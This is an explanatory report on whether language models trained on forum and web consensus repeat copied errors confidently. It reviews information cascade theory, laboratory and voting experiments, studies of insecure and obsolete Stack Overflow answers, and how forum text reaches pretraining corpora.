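# Do language models trained on forum consensus repeat its errors with confidence?

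## What is an information cascade, and when does it settle on a wrong answer?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text, much of it from public web pages. These pages include forums and question-and-answer sites, where people answer strangers' questions and vote on each other's answers. People who post there have often read the earlier answers, and sometimes they repeat one that is wrong. The question is whether language models learn these copied errors and repeat them with confidence.

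In one familiar example, teachers and quiz-show hosts have long repeated the false claim that the Great Wall of China is the only human structure visible from the Moon. The wall is only a few metres wide, the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and the astronauts who went there could not see it. Writers were printing the claim decades before anyone left the atmosphere, so the people who first spread it could not have checked it.

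A *popular falsehood* is a false claim stated as true in many documents, whatever made it popular. A *cascade error* is a popular falsehood that spread because people copied earlier answers without adding evidence of their own. The Great Wall claim looks like a cascade error, but it is hard to be sure because nobody kept a record of who got it from whom.

### What a language model takes from its text

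Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It learns to do this in *pretraining*, when a training algorithm runs it over a *pretraining corpus*, a body of text that can hold trillions of tokens. At each position, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability the model gives that token. When the same context appears many times with different continuations, the average penalty is smallest if the model's probability for each continuation equals the fraction of times it occurs.

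Suppose a corpus contained the words "From the Moon, the Great Wall is" a hundred times, followed by "visible" in seventy cases and "invisible" in thirty. A model that had learned nothing else would give the two words probabilities of 70% and 30%. In real corpora, exact contexts seldom repeat, and a model also draws on related text about eyesight, distances and astronauts. Frequency therefore influences the answer but doesn't determine it, and only experiments can show how strong the influence is.

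A program can turn the model's probabilities into text by drawing tokens at random in proportion to them, in which case the imaginary model would get the Great Wall wrong seven times in ten. If the program instead always takes the most probable token, a method called *greedy decoding*, the model would get it wrong every time, even though only 70% of the documents did.

A *base model* is a language model at the end of pretraining. It continues text, so it may respond to a forum question with a plausible forum answer, mistakes included. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, people's ratings of competing answers, or automatic rewards. This can suppress an error that the base model would have repeated, and it can also change how sure the model sounds. A *confident falsehood* is a false answer that the model gives high probability or states without hedging.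 A model may state an answer without hedging even when its probabilities are spread over several alternatives. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers, about 80% of them are right.

### A line of people with hidden evidence

The theory of how sensible people can reach a wrong answer by copying one another comes from economics. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a line of people who decide one after another whether to adopt some behaviour. Adopting costs 1/2 and is worth either 1 or 0, with equal chances, so the decision amounts to a question with two possible answers, A and B.

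Each person has one private piece of evidence, called a *signal*, which points to the right answer with probability p. This probability is above one half and the same for everyone, and the signals are independent given the right answer. Each person sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Everyone wants to be right, gains nothing from agreeing with the others, and knows that the others reason the same way.

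By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, a signal for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1−p). If p = 2/3, a signal for A doubles those odds and a signal for B halves them. Opposite signals therefore cancel, and only the difference between the two counts matters. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, follows the first few people by name, which is the easiest way to see the argument.

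Ann goes first. She has only her own signal, so she follows it, and everyone after her can infer her signal from her choice. Suppose she answers A.

Bob combines Ann's signal, which favours A, with his own. If his also favours A, he answers A. If his favours B, the two signals cancel and the odds are 1:1. We assume that an indifferent person follows their own signal, so Bob answers B. Either way, others can infer his signal from his answer, as they could from Ann's.

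Carol comes third. If Ann and Bob both answered A, the odds before she consults her own signal are 4:1 for A. A signal for B would lower them to 2:1, which still favours A. So Carol follows the earlier answers whatever her own signal is, which is called an *information cascade*. Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from Carol's answer, because she would have given it either way. He faces the same 4:1 odds and also answers A, as does everyone after him.

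If Ann and Bob disagreed, their signals cancel, Carol stands where Ann stood, and Dan stands where Bob did. The line thus runs in pairs until some pair agrees, which gives one answer a lead of two. Both members of a pair are right with probability p², both are wrong with probability (1−p)², and they split with probability 2p(1−p). A wrong cascade can begin at the first pair, or at the second after one split, or at the third after two splits, and so on:

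(1−p)² × [1 + 2p(1−p) + (2p(1−p))² + …] = (1−p)² / (1 − 2p(1−p)) = (1−p)² / (p² + (1−p)²)

The last step holds because the three probabilities for a pair add up to one. With p = 2/3, the result is (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5, so nearly the whole line settles permanently on the wrong answer one time in five.

Copying helps the individual. Ann, who has only her own signal, is wrong one time in three, so Carol does well to copy. But the group does worse than it could, because people who sensibly copy others ignore their own signals. If 101 people with equally reliable signals answered in separate rooms, the majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, several hundred times less often than the cascade.

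Wrong cascades are more likely on harder questions, where p is lower. The chance of one is 40% at p = 0.55 and about 1% at p = 0.9. Cascades also start early. At p = 2/3, an average of 3.6 people act on their own evidence before one begins, and the chance that none has begun after twenty people is about 3 in 10,000. The order in which people arrive can determine the answer. If two A signals come before two B signals, the line settles on A, but it settles on B if the same four signals come in reverse order.

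The figure of 1/5 assumes that indifferent people follow their own signal. In the 1992 paper, they toss a coin instead. Bob's answer of A might then come from either an A signal or a coin toss, but Carol still does best to copy two matching answers, and wrong cascades become more common. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives the chance of a wrong cascade as (1−p)(1−βp) / (1−2βp(1−p)), where β is the probability that indifferent people follow their own signal. At p = 2/3, this is 1/5 for β = 1 and 2/7, about 29%, for the coin toss (β = 1/2). In Goeree and colleagues' experiments, indifferent people followed their own signal 85% of the time, which would make the chance 23%.

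Banerjee (1992) arrived at the same idea independently in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and gives an example of how bad the outcome can be. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and common knowledge slightly favours A, at 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them hold signals that B is better, but the one person with a signal for A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, which leaves only the common knowledge favouring A, so the second person goes to A and everyone else follows. The second person loses little by joining in but deprives everyone later in line of a piece of evidence. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

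*Herding* is any convergence of judgments that comes from seeing other people's judgments. An information cascade is one strict form of it.

### How much evidence a thousand answers contain

Suppose a thousand people have answered A, and all but the first two were in a cascade. A newcomer who treated the answers as a thousand independent signals would compute odds of 2 to the power of 1,000 in favour of A, but the correct odds are 4:1. A thousand copied answers may contain the evidence of only two or three people, so a reader who counts each answer as separate evidence will be far too confident. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues derive a general version of this result, called the Two-Signal Principle. It states that, under suitable conditions, all the choices in the line together reveal less information than two signals of the strongest kind anyone could receive.

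Pretraining rewards a language model for assigning probabilities that match its training text. That text contains the thousand answers but not the history that would show they were copied. A perfectly informed reader would give the claim an 80% chance of being true, but if nearly all the documents agree, nothing in the next-token penalty pushes the model towards that figure. We can't tell from the theory whether models mistake copies for evidence in practice.

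The result also depends on how coarse the choices are. Carol can answer A or B, and neither answer reveals how close she came to giving the other. If each person reported an exact probability instead, the next person could work out the signal behind it, and the group would eventually learn the truth. The survey extends this to any setting in which small differences in belief produce differences in behaviour. Also, if there is always some chance that the next person holds a signal of almost any strength, such as a proof or a direct measurement, no lead is large enough to make everyone ignore their own signal.

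An upvote conveys very little information, while a written answer can include a reason or a link that the reader can check. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues deliberately studied the least informative case, in which people see only what others did. Their model therefore fits bare assertions and vote counts better than threads in which people argue and explain their reasoning.

The order in which people speak also matters. If the best-informed person speaks first, the second person defers at once, and everyone after that relies on a single signal. If the first speaker is slightly less well informed than the rest, the second person uses their own evidence, which leaves people further back better off. This is a concern for any site where the most respected member tends to answer first.

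### Why a small correction can break a cascade

A cascade is fragile because it rests on very few signals. Suppose that after the thousand people have answered A, someone publishes a test result that favours B and is exactly as accurate as one person's signal. A's lead shrinks from two signals to one. The next person with a signal for B then faces even odds, follows that signal and answers B. Choices carry information again, so later people can learn from them. Under the coin-toss rule, an even weaker result is enough, since the second of the two founding answers may have been a coin toss. The number of imitators makes no difference, because the published result has to outweigh only the last informative choice, "even if millions subsequently imitated", as Bikhchandani and colleagues put it.

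Occasional public evidence also improves the outcome. In the 1992 paper's calculation for p = 0.75 under the coin-toss rule, a line of 1,000 people ends in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal along the line raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

Fragility helps test the theory, because other causes of conformity have the opposite effect. When people conform to avoid punishment, or because a product is more useful if others own it too, each new adopter makes the pattern harder to change. The Great Wall claim does not behave like a fragile cascade, since it has survived public denials by astronauts. Either most people who repeat it never heard the corrections, or it persists for some reason other than inference from earlier choices.

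Language models add a complication that the 1992 theory did not address. A correction changes what the next person in line does, but it doesn't remove what earlier people wrote. People may abandon an error within a year while the old pages stay online, and a pretraining corpus can include all of those pages at once. Determining how much this happens requires examining the corpora.

### What happened in the laboratory

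Economists have tested the model with urns and coloured balls. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first such experiment in 1997, according to the review in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026). Six people in turn guessed which of two urns was in use, each after drawing one ball privately, with p = 2/3. Goeree and colleagues counted a cascade that formed and held to the sixth person in 64% of the 45 sequences, and one that formed and then broke in another 27%. Cascades were common, as the theory predicts, but people whose ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, which the theory does not allow.

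Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people who joined cascades had used Bayes' rule to decide. They found little evidence that people had, and the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

Six people are also too few to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people at Caltech and UCLA in 2002 and 2003. In some sequences, one urn held 5 blue and 4 red balls and the other held the reverse, so p was 5/9. In the others, the split was 6 to 3, so p was 6/9. Everyone saw each guess on screen as it was made, and earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. According to the theory, practically every sequence should have locked into a cascade and stayed there, but a cascade formed and lasted to the end in only 8 of the 116 sequences with 40 people. The percentages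 below are the shares of these 40-person sequences in which a cascade had formed and nobody had yet broken it.

| Accuracy of each signal | After 6 choices | After 10 | After 20 | After 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 36% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| 6/9 | 53% | 42% | 32% | 13% |
| Prediction of the theory | 98–99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results varied a good deal between groups. In the sessions with 20 deciders and an accuracy of 6/9, 13% of sequences had an unbroken cascade after the twentieth choice, compared with 32% in the longer sessions. But the strict prediction fails on any reading of the data. Cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, between three and eight times per sequence on average. Goeree and colleagues call them "ephemeral" in the published version (2007).

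When someone broke a cascade, that person held a contrary signal 84% of the time, so later players had good reason to take the break seriously. Three quarters of the choices immediately after a break matched the chooser's own signal. Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, but make them less often when the expected loss is larger. Contradicting a cascade carries a smaller expected loss when a person's own signal also contradicts it, so dissent gives later players evidence about the dissenter's private signal. In that model, beliefs converge on the truth if the line of players is long enough.

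"Long enough" may be very long. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct only about 21% of the time; otherwise, it formed around the same wrong answer. The drift is still towards the truth, because when a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time.

Other experiments suggest that people break cascades so readily because they lean too heavily on their own evidence. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that the average player goes against their own signal only when the odds that it is wrong exceed 2:1. A perfectly rational player would do so at any odds above 1:1. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on that paper, objected that Weizsäcker estimated quantities the experimenters had announced to the players, such as the accuracy of the signals, and that these estimates could make rational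 players look irrational. Their objection concerns the size of the bias. Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021), in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, found further support for the bias using a different design, in which players stated their beliefs on a continuous scale. Overconfidence in one's own signal fitted their results, while the rival explanation, that players fail to notice when earlier statements repeat the same information, did not.

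Weizsäcker's threshold also helps explain a result that Goeree and colleagues report in a footnote. They ran one extra session with an accuracy of 3/4 and 20 deciders, and cascades formed and lasted in 28 of 30 sequences. When the crowd leads by two and a person's own signal disagrees, the net evidence favours the crowd by one signal. At an accuracy of 5/9 the odds are then 5:4, far below 2:1, and lasting cascades were almost absent. At 6/9 the odds are exactly 2:1, and a few cascades lasted. At 3/4 they are 3:1, and nearly all lasted. The fit is rough, because players make mistakes that lower the true odds a little, and one session is thin evidence. Still, the results suggest that lasting cascades are rare when each person's evidence is weak and common when it is fairly good. Cascades are also usually right when the evidence is fairly good. At p = 3/4, the formula gives a wrong one 10% of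 the time.

So the strict theory, in which learning stops for good after a handful of people, fails in the laboratory in the cases where such a stop would do most harm. A weaker claim still holds: people's choices reveal less than the evidence behind them, so groups learn more slowly than they could. How this applies to the web is conjecture, because every player in these experiments had a signal, had to answer, and earned money for being right. Someone who repeats the Great Wall claim online has usually never looked into it, and so has no evidence of their own for overconfidence to protect.

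### Other ways for a falsehood to become popular

People may all agree without having copied anyone, either because they all know the answer or because they are all wrong independently. Falsehoods can become popular in four other ways that matter here.

A majority can be wrong because its members relied on a *shared bad source*. If 101 people consult the same encyclopedia and it has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong one time in three, even if they never see each other's answers. A large group protects against error when its members judge independently, and a shared source removes that independence as thoroughly as copying does.

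Another is *reputation*. Neill (2005), in *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations*, separates informational cascades, in which people follow others because the others may know something, from reputational ones, in which people follow because they would lose approval by dissenting. A person in a reputational cascade may know that the crowd is wrong. Banerjee similarly distinguishes herding for information from herding by managers who need to convince an employer that they are competent. The two motives can combine. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the urn experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, and substantial cascades appeared there as well. Forums that display scores next to people's names give users both motives.

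*Repetition* affects people individually, without anyone having to reason about what others know. People tend to rate a statement as truer once they have met it several times, even when every repetition comes from the same place. Finally, in a *deliberate campaign*, a company, a government or a handful of enthusiasts posts the same claim under many names, so what looks like agreement among many people comes from a single source.

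These differences affect which remedies work. A single good public correction should break an informational cascade, but it will do little against a reputational one, where people conform to protect their reputations even if they know better. The differences matter less for a pretraining corpus, because all of these routes leave much the same trace of many documents that assert the same false claim. To show that a falsehood is a cascade error, a researcher needs to know the order in which people answered and what each of them could see at the time, which a count of web pages doesn't show. Most tests of models can therefore establish only that a model repeats a popular falsehood, not that the falsehood is a cascade error.

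### The links between a copied answer and a confident model

No single study has traced an error from the first person who copied it to a model's output, so the evidence has to be pieced together from separate studies. A model can inherit a cascade error and state it confidently only if each of the following is true.

1. People on forums must converge on wrong answers because they see earlier answers or votes. The urn experiments make this plausible, and field experiments in which researchers planted votes on live websites test it more directly.
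2. The wrong answers must enter the pretraining corpus in quantity, with any corrections too rare or too far away to offset them.
3. The model's answer must depend on how often the corpus contains a claim.
4. Where documents contradict each other, the model must side with the more numerous ones, even if the others are more accurate or come from better sources. Copying may help the error here, because copies tend to make the same mistake in the same form, while independent mistakes scatter.
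5. The error must survive post-training.
6. The model must give the false answer a high probability or state it without hedging, though the documents behind it may contain the evidence of only two or three people.

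## Do forums push wrong answers to the top?

People on a forum can follow one another by repeating an answer they have read or by voting for one that already has votes. Votes are easier to study, because researchers can add them to randomly chosen answers and see whether later users add more. They would still have to check the answers to find out whether the ones that benefit are wrong.

### What one planted vote does

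A comment may have a high score because it is good or because its first few votes were lucky. To separate the two causes, researchers have to assign votes without regard to merit. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) did this on a news site whose readers vote on each other's comments. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers gave some comments an upvote, gave others a downvote, and left the rest alone for comparison.

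Compared with untouched comments, comments given a planted upvote were 32% more likely to be upvoted by the next person who saw them, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if the next viewer had a 5% chance of upvoting a comment anyway, the planted vote would raise that chance to 6.6%.

Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. In the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor explains that some users added their own downvotes while others corrected the score, and the two reactions cancelled out over time. Duncan Watts, a researcher not involved in the study, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to understand if people on that site tended to upvote in general.

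Votes can attract more votes simply by drawing attention. Taylor and the other researchers therefore checked whether the planted votes changed how people voted as well as how many voted, and found that they did both. The share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so opinion change explains at least part of the result. This herding is much weaker than an information cascade, where people's own opinions would make no difference.

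The effect also depended on the topic. Upvotes snowballed on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, general news or "fun". The IT result is a reason to doubt that the experiment applies to programming forums, where researchers have done most of the work on wrong answers. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether herding is stronger on subjective topics. If it is, it should be weakest on questions whose answers people can check.

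Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where users submit links and posts and vote on them. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, with equal probability. It recorded the post's score four days later. Across 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%, excluding the program's own votes, so Reddit users did not fully correct the downvotes.

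Scores were spread very unevenly around these averages. The median post ended with a score of 2 with or without a planted upvote, but the upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. A planted downvote lowered the median to 1 without changing the chance of a very high score.

The two sites also ranked posts differently. Reddit ranks them by score, while Glenski and colleagues say the 2013 site ranked them only by time. A vote on Reddit therefore changes how many people see a post as well as what they think of it. That might explain why the effect of the downvotes lasted, since fewer people see a post downvoted early and can vote it back up, but Glenski and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

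Neither experiment involved right and wrong answers. The planted votes went to good and bad posts alike, so the results show that luck can lift a post but give no reason to think bad posts gain more than good ones.

### Position, acceptance and score on question sites

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Users vote answers up or down, and the answers with the highest scores appear first. The person who asked the question can also mark one answer as accepted. Users earn reputation points when others upvote their posts.

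In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. They used regression to see which features of the competing answers, recorded just before each vote, predicted the voter's choice. The strongest predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the competing answers. The author's reputation, the number of links and readability mattered little. Position and word share had more influence when there were more answers, which could mean that people take more shortcuts when there is more to read.

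Voters were also more likely to choose a given answer after the asker had accepted it than before. They may have had good reason, because the asker is often the only person who has tried the solution. But askers relied on an answer's length and position on the page even more than voters did, and the correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2. Burghardt and colleagues call their results "consistent with, but not proof of" the idea that people use shortcuts instead of weighing every answer. Good answers may simply be longer and appear higher on the page.

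Researchers can remove that doubt by shuffling the answers. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick the most correct answer to each of ten real questions about English. One group of 270 workers saw two or eight answers in random order without scores. Another group of 228 saw answers sorted by randomly assigned scores, which were also shown. Workers in the second group chose from the top half of the list 58% of the time when there were two answers and 68% of the time when there were eight, although the order was unrelated to quality. Without scores, workers also favoured the top of a list of eight, but when there were two answers they preferred the second.

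The scores had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for position. Workers who saw scores moved their mouse over the lower answers less often, so the scores seem to have worked by drawing attention to the top of the page. The design can't fully separate the effects of score and position, since the highest-scored answer always came first.

Stack Exchange also ran an accidental experiment in August 2009, when it stopped listing tied answers from oldest to newest and began ordering them at random. On Stack Overflow pages with fifteen answers, voters choosing between two tied answers picked the older one about 45% of the time when it always came first, and about 35% of the time when the order was random. A random order puts the older answer first half the time, so voters must have picked it only about 25% of the time when it came second, which means that moving up one place nearly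 doubled its chances.

Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, reached a similar conclusion about position using a different method. An answer's quality raises both its early and later votes, so an ordinary regression attributes some of the effect of quality to early votes. To avoid this, they used an *instrument*, a variable that affects later votes only by changing early ones. Economists have used distance to the nearest college as an instrument to estimate how education affects wages. On three Stack Exchange sites, Dev and colleagues found that ordinary regression had overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the influence of position by a factor of up to 1.9. These estimates are reliable only if the instrument affects later votes in no other way, and nobody can test that from the data alone.

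Not every experiment finds an effect of position. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) asked 91 people to rate the helpfulness of code in a mock version of Stack Overflow. Neither position nor score made a significant difference to the ratings, but explanatory comments in the code did. The sample was small, and rating each piece of code differs from scrolling down a page in search of a fix. Still, the result suggests that people can disregard position when they have to judge each answer separately.

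On question sites, an answer's vote count probably matters less than its position on the page. But votes determine that position, so a few early votes can keep helping an answer for years. This can produce the same runaway success as a cascade, even when people upvote the answer because it appears first and infer nothing from what earlier voters knew.

### Are the popular answers wrong?

Computer security is a good subject for testing this, because experts have clear rules about which methods are unsafe. Anyone who offers insecure code as a solution implies that it is fit to use, even though the code itself is not a false statement. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, applied such rules to Stack Overflow answers about Java. They extracted 25,855 pieces of code that appeared to use security libraries, used a program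 to find the 8,690 that had at least one near-copy, and labelled those by hand. After setting aside code unrelated to security, they had 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

In a typical case, a programmer's app won't connect to a server because it can't verify the server's certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. The insecure answer supplies a few lines of code that make the app accept every certificate. The error goes away, but an attacker can now pose as the server. Of the 505 answers about encrypted connections, 355 were insecure.

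The table compares the two groups. "Copies" is the average number of similar pieces of code in a group of near-copies.

| | Secure | Insecure | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 | No significant difference (p = 0.97) |
| Average views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,580 | Significant, negligible size |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 | Significant, negligible size |
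| Copies | 3.0 | 3.8 | Significant, negligible size |
| Share accepted by the asker | 38% | 37% | Not reported |

The gap between average scores of 5 and 14 doesn't show that voters generally prefer insecure code. Chen and colleagues compared ranks instead of averages, which in effect tests whether a randomly chosen insecure answer tends to outscore a randomly chosen secure one, and they found no sign that it does. The difference in averages must therefore come mostly from a few insecure answers with very high scores. Those few may still matter a good deal, since many people read them.

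The difference in copies is statistically significant but small. Chen and colleagues measured it with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random insecure group is larger than a random secure one minus the chance that it is smaller. The value was 0.13, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every insecure group is larger than every secure one.

Acceptance didn't help readers find secure answers either. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. Even among answers from users with at least 20,000 reputation points, whom the site calls "trusted users", 34% were insecure.

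For Java security, votes and acceptance failed to push wrong answers down, but they pushed them up only in a few very popular posts. The 45% figure covers only code that appears more than once on the site, because Chen and colleagues used near-copies to choose their sample.

The largest insecure group contained 32 versions of the code that accepts every certificate, 13 of them in accepted answers. One answer warned readers not to use the code in a finished product, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had no warning. Across the whole sample, 109 users had posted the same code more than once, so several copies can reflect only one person's knowledge. One of these users, an Android expert, had posted nine insecure pieces. In a random sample of 103 reposts, 46 did not directly answer the question. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the reposters wanted to collect points.

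Developers also copy insecure code from forums into their own software. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found insecure code from Stack Overflow in 196,403 Android apps. Figl and colleagues cite a study in which developers often chose code by its score and accepted status without considering whether it was secure.

### Answers that go out of date

Some answers were right by the standards of the time when people upvoted them, and they kept those votes after the standards changed. Chen and colleagues found 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009. Nearly all of them used methods that, according to the paper, researchers showed to be broken only in 2011 or 2012. Users do sometimes correct insecure answers. In one thread, the accepted answer from 2011 recommended DES, an encryption method that is no longer safe. Commenters pointed out the problem, and someone posted a secure answer in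 2013.

To measure how often users correct obsolete answers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched for answers with comments containing words such as "obsolete" or "deprecated". They found 52,177. When they checked a sample by hand, about a quarter were false alarms, so they drew more until they had 669 answers that were obsolete. Users had updated only 20.5% of these and had added a new answer in another 6.3% of cases. When users did respond, they took 118 days on average. Of the full set, 44.1% were accepted answers, and the researchers found no case in which the asker had later accepted a different answer instead.

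In 58.4% of cases, the complaint came within 24 hours of the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably already out of date when posted. The share among all obsolete answers may be lower, because new posts get the most attention and an answer that goes out of date five years later may never get a comment.

Two of their other findings make the problem look smaller. First, 63.8% of the obsolete answers still worked for people with older software, so it would be misleading to call them wrong. Second, even in the worst-affected topic, only 0.36% of answers had a comment flagging them as obsolete. The true share must be higher, since many obsolete answers have no such comment. Users had updated only 5.7% of the answers that mention a superseded internet standard.

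Editors do clean up some areas, however, and a study's results can depend on when the researchers downloaded the data. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six security studies with newer copies of the site's data, and four gave significantly different results. In the original study of Python code, 9.8% of accepted answers contained something insecure. With data from four years later, the figure was 2.2%.

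The changes did not all go in that direction. In the original study, 30% of flawed pieces of C and C++ code improved after one revision and 42% after three or more. In the newer data, the figures were 3% and 7%. Some of these shifts may be due as much to the tools as to the site, because Jallow and Bugiel could not always get the original software. In the original study, 91% of the answers flagged by one detection program were actually insecure, compared with only 11% in the replication, so any trend based on that program's counts is doubtful.

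Jallow and Bugiel repeated two studies on the misuse of encryption in Java, but not the study by Chen and colleagues. The results of both were stable. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that only specialists can spot and fix the errors in this niche. If they are right, mistakes last longest where few readers can recognise them.

### Why a high score does not prove copying

Voters tend to follow earlier votes, and some insecure answers are very popular. Herding could explain their popularity, but other explanations fit at least as well.

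An answer's age can affect its score, because older answers have had more time to collect votes. Insecure answers in the Java sample were only slightly older than secure ones (Cliff's delta was 0.07), so age can't explain much about the typical answer's score. It could still matter for the few posts with very high scores.

Convenience is a more convincing explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that programmers under time pressure like a short fix that works, and the secure alternative takes more effort. Anyone can paste in the code that accepts every certificate, see the error disappear and upvote the answer in good faith. A thousand people could do this without looking at the score, each knowing that the code runs but not having tested whether it is safe. The vote would be lopsided because they had all missed the same problem, so hiding the scores would not help.

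The size of the herding effect is another reason for caution. In the 2013 experiment, one planted upvote raised final scores by 25%. An increase that size would raise the average secure answer's score from 5 to about 6, still far below 14. Several early votes might raise scores much more, especially where votes also determine position, but the experiments planted only one vote on each post, so they didn't measure how the effect builds up.

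There is also evidence that votes carry information about quality. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Burghardt and colleagues averaged out the effect of position and compared workers who had seen made-up scores with those who had seen none. The two groups largely preferred the same answers, with correlations of 0.67 for two answers and 0.80 for eight, so an answer's content evidently matters regardless of the score shown beside it. This agreement shows that some answers appeal to most people, but such answers can still be flawed, like the insecure code above.

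*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) estimated herding and position effects in the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities and found that both vary a lot. Voters in mathematical communities were among the most likely to side with the majority. Liu and colleagues link this to mathematics being exact and provable. People who can all check a proof will agree without copying one another, so frequent agreement may be a sign of knowledge.

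Luck also affects which posts become popular. Dev and colleagues cite a study of Reddit in which users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The link was the same each time, so its quality can't explain the difference. They also cite an experiment that collected independent judgments on 400 pairs of images from Reddit. The images' scores on the site did not predict very well which one people preferred. Both results concern taste and attention more than truth, but they show that a score can differ from what people would choose on their own.

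### What would settle the question

The most direct test would use questions whose answers experts have checked. Researchers would show the same answers to several groups, giving an early vote to a right answer in some groups and to a wrong one in others. Further groups would vote without seeing any scores, with the answers in random order. If wrong answers won mainly in the groups where they had received the early vote, the cause would be herding or the answers' position. If they won just as often when nobody could see the scores, the cause would be either the answers' appeal or the voters' not knowing what was wrong with them. Researchers could tell which by explaining the error to some of the voters.

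Burghardt and colleagues propose a simpler experiment, in which Mechanical Turk workers vote one after another and the researchers compare the winning answers with those people choose when the effect of an answer's position is averaged out. This would show whether voting in sequence changes which answer wins, but an expert would still have to judge whether that answer is correct.

To call the result an information cascade, researchers would also need to know what each voter believed before seeing the other votes. Stack Exchange's public data don't show this. They include the day of each vote but not the time, and Liu and colleagues note that the data record only the votes people cast. They don't show which answers a visitor read but didn't vote on, or which answers were correct.

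## How do forum posts and votes reach a model?

A wrong answer on a forum can reach a language model as text in its pretraining corpus. The answer's votes can also influence the model, because developers use votes to choose documents and to train models to prefer some answers over others. An assistant that searches the web can also find the answer when someone asks a question.

### Forum text in pretraining corpora

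Most of the text in open pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of public web pages and lets anyone download them. To find out what kinds of page these are, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, had a large language model label web pages by format, trained a much smaller model to reproduce the labels, and ran the smaller model over a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens. Comment sections, a category that includes discussion forums, made up 8.3% of the corpus, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs, 11.5% for product pages and 9.0% for news articles. Question-and-answer forums such as Stack Exchange and Quora were a separate category and made up at most 2.7%.

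Forums and comment sections together therefore supplied at most about 11% of the text, and some of that was comments under articles. Most of the training text about a popular claim comes from other kinds of page. For instance, the documents that support disputed medical claims come mainly from commercial sites, blogs and news. So the worry about "forum consensus" is largely a worry about the whole web, where a falsehood may have started on a forum or reached one from elsewhere.

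Forums may still supply most of the text on narrow questions, such as how to get past a certificate error in an Android app. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format were almost independent, but they used only 24 topics, which are too broad to show where the text on such a question comes from.

Developers usually remove repeated passages before training, which makes some popular claims appear less often. Olmo 3, a 2025 family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on a corpus called Dolma 3. *SwaFlow* (2026), whose researchers prepared the corpus for their own models, reports that Dolma 3's makers marked passages for removal in 14.3% of its web documents. Those passages made up only 1.63% of the text. This method catches word-for-word copies, so if a hundred people retell the Great Wall claim in their own words, all hundred documents remain.

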